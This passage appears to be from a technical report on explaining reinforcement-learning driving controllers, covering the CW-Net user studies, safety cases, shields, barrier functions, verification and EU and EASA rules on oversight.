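Kenny and colleagues described these three situations because the explanations had helped, so the cases do not show how often the display would confuse or mislead a driver. The tests took place on a closed course or private lot with an experienced safety driver. Nobody repeated the cyclist test without the display, so the driver's growing caution could have come partly from repeating a risky test. Seven of the nine authors worked at Motional, so a test by another company or a university would be valuable.

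### Would other people learn the same thing?

In the preprint, 120 people took part in an online study that recreated the three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, while a control group saw a generic one intended to take about as much effort to read. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief (for example, that the cone had stopped the car).

The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it. This difference is about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings, which is very large for a study of this kind. It is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

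The result shows that people can understand the display well enough to give up a wrong belief. But the driver's first guess was wrong in all three situations, so the test could not measure whether people can tell when to give up a belief. They could do well by always rejecting the driver's guess, just as one simple rule was enough to do well in the racing study by Vamshi and Yang.

The version in *Nature* reports different studies. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes one with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another, on situational awareness, with 99 people who passed attention checks. The second study compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a more demanding comparison than a generic explanation, because speed and steering are good clues to what a car will do next.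 People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.

The scenes in the second study came from public roads, which MIT News places in Las Vegas. Tomov also mentions data from public roads there. The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car during those recordings, so they don't show how CW-Net drives in traffic. The participants also did not control a car. Nobody has shown that the explanations reduce crashes, or that a driver would understand them quickly enough to take over in time.

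### Named types or example states?

CW-Net replaces example states with named types. A driver can read "close to cyclist" faster than they can compare a street with several pictures. Each type also covers many scenes, so the explanation depends less on whether the designer picked a good example. Kenny and colleagues add that the type shows engineers which part of the training data is influencing the car. After the stop at the cone, they would know to look at scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle".

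But using named concepts requires a large labelled dataset, whereas PW-Net needs only a few chosen examples. The list of names is also fixed before training, so if the car meets a situation without a name, such as a fallen tree, the display can only show it as a mixture of the existing concepts.

The larger drawback, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, is that people cannot tell from a type why the network assigned a scene to it. At the cone, the driver could see that the planner was acting as if a vehicle had stopped ahead, but had no example to compare with the road. A prototype would at least have provided one, although the network's measure of similarity might not have matched the driver's judgment.

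Kenny and colleagues suggest combining the two, since people reason with both general rules and remembered cases. The display could name the type, and an engineer could later open the training scenes closest to the recorded one. If most of them showed a vehicle at the same sort of bend, the engineer could test the car at another bend with no vehicle. Pictures would probably be too much for the driver to take in. The Rundown, citing the project's website, reports that drivers needed time to interpret even the percentages and that a finished product would have to avoid distracting them.

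## Why is such an explanation not proof that a controller is safe?

In the cyclist test, Motional's display helped the driver suspect a fault, but only the car's fixed safety rules prevented a crash. A company needs a different kind of evidence to show that a car is safe to put on the road.

### What a safety case has to establish

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim covers every state in a stated operating range and limits how often the system may fail:

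for all conditions in the operating range: probability of a serious failure per hour ≤ p

For the small car, the range might be dry town roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h, and p might be one in ten million.

An RDX supports a much narrower claim than that the controller is safe. For example, it might show that in this state the agent expects braking to score 3 points more than keeping speed, mainly because of collisions. A prototype match shows only that this state resembles a certain example in the network's features. Both could be true even when the car is about to crash.

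An engineer could try to show that the controller is safe in general by checking many explanations. At one a minute, the engineer could check 2,400 in a 40-hour week. If these are a random sample of the car's decisions and none shows a fault, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 2,400 decisions, or 1 in 800, are faulty. The small car makes 800 decisions in 80 seconds, so it could still make a faulty one about every 80 seconds on average. The calculation also assumes that every fault is visible in its explanation, which isn't true if the critic is wrong or the reward components are badly defined.

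Regulators distinguish evidence that a system is safe from evidence that it is explainable. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and lists explainability as a separate theme. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study of an agent developed with a digital copy of London's area control centre, and the study's assurance goal is explainability. Meeting that goal would be useful but would not prove the agent safe, because an agent that is easy to understand can still steer two aircraft too close together.

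### What an average leaves out

Suppose the small car can pass a parked lorry in two ways. One has a 1 per cent chance of a crash, with a penalty of 100 points, and the other always causes a scrape, with a penalty of 1 point. The collision value is −1 for both, so the RDX shows no difference in collisions. The bars are accurate because the designer's reward makes the agent indifferent between the two, but most passengers would not be indifferent.

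Discounting hides risk too. At γ = 0.99, a 100-point penalty for a crash 30 seconds away counts as only 4.9 points now, so a collision value of −1 could also mean a 20 per cent chance of a crash in 30 seconds.

A network that predicts a distribution for each component, as Lin, Zhao and colleagues did for learned parts of the reward, would separate the scrape from the crash:

| | Certain scrape | Possible crash |
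|---|---|---|
| Average collision value | −1 | −1 |
| Chance of losing more than 50 points | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | −1 | −100 |

To deal with discounting, an engineer could train a separate predictor to estimate the probability that the car crashes within ten seconds. Its training label would be 1 if the car crashes in that time and 0 otherwise, so the average label is the probability of a crash. This prediction would not be part of the Q-value, so it could warn of a crash but would not explain the agent's choice.

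But these predictions have to come from data, and a competent agent rarely crashes, so they share CrystalBox's difficulty with rare penalties. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write that rare collisions also make learning to act slow and unstable, because the agent seldom experiences their consequences.

Simulators can help because an engineer can start many runs with a pedestrian already stepping into the road, which gives the critic plenty of crashes to learn from. This does not bias the Q-values, since each one refers to a particular starting state. Making pedestrians step out more often than they really do would bias the Q-values unless the engineer reweighted the runs. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the simulator uses 1 in 2, each run in which someone steps out should count 0.002 times and each other run 1.998 times. The method only covers dangers that somebody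 has thought of and the simulator can reproduce.

### When low similarity can serve as an alarm

A prototype method returns a nearest prototype for any input, even an image of a fallen tree or one from a camera covered in mud. The similarity score may show that the match is poor. In PW-Net, a squared distance of 100 gives a similarity of 0.01, compared with 2.40 for the pedestrian example at the crossing. The car could sound an alarm whenever its highest score falls below a threshold such as 0.1.

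This works only if the software uses the raw scores. If it converts them into percentages that add up to 100, scores of 0.010 and 0.005 become 67 and 33 per cent, and a state unlike either prototype looks like a fairly good match for the first.

Ordinary states also have to score well, which is hard to achieve with only four prototypes. The engineer should set the threshold using ordinary drives that were not used in training. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary decisions would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Waiting until the score has been low for one second would probably remove many of these, but at 10 metres per second the car travels 10 metres in that time. Measuring the distance to thousands of recorded states instead of a few prototypes should also reduce false alarms.

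The hardest requirement to meet is that the encoder gives unfamiliar states unfamiliar features. Nothing in PW-Net's training ensures this, so a person lying in the road might closely match the "clear road ahead" prototype. A low similarity score is therefore a good reason for caution, but a high score is weak evidence that the state is familiar. Engineers can measure how often an alarm based on this score misses unfamiliar scenes, but only for the kinds of scenes they think to test.

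A separate rule, such as slowing to a stop, would also have to take over from PW-Net when the alarm sounds. Otherwise, the car would coast towards whatever it had failed to recognise.

### Proving what a network will do

Engineers can sometimes prove a claim about all the states in a range. *Reachability analysis* does this by passing a whole set of states through the network at once. Suppose a very simple controller calculates its braking command as:

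braking = 0.5 × speed − 0.2 × distance to the obstacle

If the speed is between 9 and 11 metres per second and the distance is between 18 and 22 metres, the command is at least 0.5 × 9 − 0.2 × 22 = 0.1 and at most 0.5 × 11 − 0.2 × 18 = 1.9. The car therefore brakes in all of the infinitely many states in that range. For a real network, the program does a similar calculation layer by layer. It then uses a model of the car's motion to find all the states the car could reach next, and repeats the process for each later time step. If none of the reachable states is a collision, the car is safe for the period checked, provided the model is right.

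The calculated sets are usually too large. If two neurons output the same number x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a program that tracks only each neuron's range will calculate that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Such errors grow over layers and time steps until the set includes a collision that could never happen, so a failed proof does not show that the car is unsafe.

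In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues make safety easier to prove by changing how the agent learns. They pass sets of disturbed inputs through the network during training and penalise large output sets. Their agents could be formally verified for input disturbances up to nine times larger than was possible for agents trained in the standard way.

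That guarantee covers only disturbances up to a stated size. For example, a proof might show that the car brakes even if its estimate of a pedestrian's position is off by 20 centimetres, but it would not cover a pedestrian the sensors missed. Guarantees are even harder to prove for controllers that use camera images, because nobody can precisely define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

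### Enforcing limits on the agent's actions

Engineers can also check each action before the car carries it out, without proving the network safe. An *action shield* uses a model of the car's surroundings to work out which actions would still leave a safe action available afterwards, and blocks the rest. This check doesn't depend on why the agent chose an action. Suppose the small car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A stationary van is 10.8 metres ahead. If the agent chooses to hold its speed for another tenth of a second, only 9.8 metres will remain, which is too little to stop in, so the shield allows only braking.

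A *control barrier function* does a similar job for continuous actions. The designer defines a function h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, for example the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. In discrete time steps, every action has to satisfy:

h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(present state)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9 and ten steps a second, a robot 5 metres from the margin may get closer by at most half a metre per step, or 5 metres per second. At 1 metre, the limit is 1 metre per second, so the robot slows as it approaches and never crosses the margin. If the agent asks for an action that breaks the rule, a filter substitutes the nearest one that obeys it, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as the smallest change that enforces the barrier. If the agent asks to approach at 8 metres per second while moving sideways, the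 filter cuts the approach to 5 and leaves the sideways motion alone. (This robot can change speed instantly. A car's barrier function would also have to allow for braking distance.)

Yang and colleagues wanted robots that would still be safe without the filter. They trained agents to cross a flat area full of obstacles, using the filter, an extra reward for respecting the barrier, both, or neither. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal in 1,000 random test layouts.

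| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse without it than an agent with no safety training, presumably because the filter had always corrected its mistakes. Similarly, a collision critic trained alongside such an agent could correctly predict almost no collisions while the filter was on, but its bars would be badly wrong once someone switched the filter off.

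The agent trained with both did much better, and a humanoid robot trained by the same method avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. But the agent still failed in 7 per cent of layouts, which is far from a safety guarantee. Even with the filter on, about 1 per cent of runs failed. Yang and colleagues prove that when a robot acts in discrete steps, their version of the filter can let h fall slightly below zero, by an amount that vanishes as the steps get shorter.

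Shields and barriers also depend on accurate inputs. Yang and colleagues wrote each barrier by hand and had to know where the obstacles were. They note that noisy estimates of a real robot's position make it hard to run an explicit filter, which is one reason they wanted to avoid using one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions using several learned barrier functions together to represent uncertainty about how the system moves, but learned barriers bring back some of the original problem.

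Filters also complicate explanations. If the agent chooses to hold speed and the filter makes the car brake, the component bars explain an action the car did not take. The display and the log should show both actions and whether the filter overrode the agent.

### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

The car's designer could also change what the agent aims for. When rewards are added up, a large enough gain in one component can offset a loss in any other. If the penalty for a crash is 100 points, the car should accept an extra 1 per cent risk of an immediate crash for anything over 1 point of progress. With a penalty of 10,000, it should still accept an extra 0.01 per cent risk for the same gain. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, note that a low-priority task with large enough rewards can still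 override a high-priority one.

They rank the tasks instead. An action a is permitted in state s only if it is nearly the best available for the top task:

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε

The maximum runs over all actions a′, and ε is the largest loss the designer will accept. Each further task has its own ε, and the last task chooses among the actions that remain. In this invented example, collisions come first, progress second, and ε is 0.5:

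| Action | Collision value | Progress value | Sum | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.1 | 40 | 39.9 | Yes |
| Hold speed | −0.3 | 44 | 43.7 | Yes |
| Accelerate | −3 | 60 | 57 | No |

An agent that adds the values accelerates. The ranked agent holds its speed, and would do so even if accelerating earned a million points of progress. An RDX would list progress as a reason that outweighs the collision risk, whereas the ranked agent's explanation shows the engineer that the collision task ruled out accelerating and that progress then decided between the other two actions.

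The ranked agent is still not provably safe in traffic. Its collision values are learned averages, so it treats the scrape and the possible crash alike, and an underestimated risk can make a dangerous action permissible. Small losses can also add up. If the car gives up 0.5 points of collision value at every step, the total loss at γ = 0.99 can reach 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points, half the penalty for a crash. Setting ε to zero would avoid this, but the car might then never leave its parking space, because standing still is nearly always slightly safer.

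### Can a supervisor act in time?

A human supervisor may not have time to use the explanation to catch what the other measures miss. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road 30 metres ahead of the small car, which is travelling at 10 metres per second and not slowing down. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so the supervisor has two seconds to read the display, decide that it is wrong and press the brake. That might be enough time to use a single warning light, but it almost certainly isn't enough for a chart of five bars, since people in the strategy game sometimes took minutes over a decision. Looking at the chart also takes the supervisor's eyes off the road.

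EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operation. At EASA's highest level of automation, a system may run with little or no human intervention in real time, so there may be nobody to read an explanation. Supervisors of slower systems have more time. For example, the operator of a solar power station can probably spend several minutes deciding whether the battery should be charging.

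### What the rules require

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires that organisations using an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of such systems, which includes understanding a system's limits, guarding against over-reliance, and being able to override or stop it. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation. Article 15 separately requires accuracy and robustness, so a good explanation would not be enough to comply.

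These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

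Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, and Articles 13 and 14 are meant to apply to them through vehicle and aviation law. The July regulation moved machinery, which includes many robots, into the same group and requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* extend a duty to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when writing new rules on AI safety components.

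EASA published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had still not responded to them, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The agency's guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until June 2026, when EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that also covers advanced automation. Comments on that draft closed in August.

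EASA holds that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, so a pilot in flight and an engineer certifying the aircraft would need different explanations. Lemos argued in 2022 that deep reinforcement learning might never control real aircraft if pilots and certification bodies could not follow its decisions. That may be right, but explanation would then be only one condition for accepting a controller, which would still have to pass every other test.

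### What explanations can add

Component values and prototypes are still useful in the safety case because they help developers find and fix faults before release. Each fix makes the car safer, even though nobody can say how many faults remain.

They can also help engineers to choose tests. No company can simulate every scene, so it makes sense to start with those where the explanation looks odd:

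- a vehicle is close ahead, but the predicted collision penalty is near zero
- two very different actions have almost the same total value
- the state is far from every prototype
- the closest prototype shows a different kind of scene from the one on the road

The engineer can then vary each scene in the simulator and count the failures. The engineer would cite these counts in the safety case, having used the explanations only to decide where to look for failures. To estimate the failure rate, the engineer also needs scenes sampled to match real driving, because a collection of odd scenes would give a misleading rate.

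After release, the company can compare predictions with events. If the predicted collision penalties for a month of driving imply 2 minor contacts and the cars record 11, either the critic is wrong or the roads have changed. A sudden fall in average similarity after a camera replacement would also warrant investigation. EASA suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect changes in data and unexpected behaviour once a system is in use, and such records could form part of the answer.

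After an accident, investigators need to know what the system computed at the time. The car should log the state, the reward-component values or prototype similarities, the action the agent chose, the action the car carried out and the exact version of the network. With that record, investigators can rerun the decision, change one thing at a time and see whether the car would still have failed to brake. A company that keeps only video would have to reconstruct the rest, and may no longer have the version of the network that was running.
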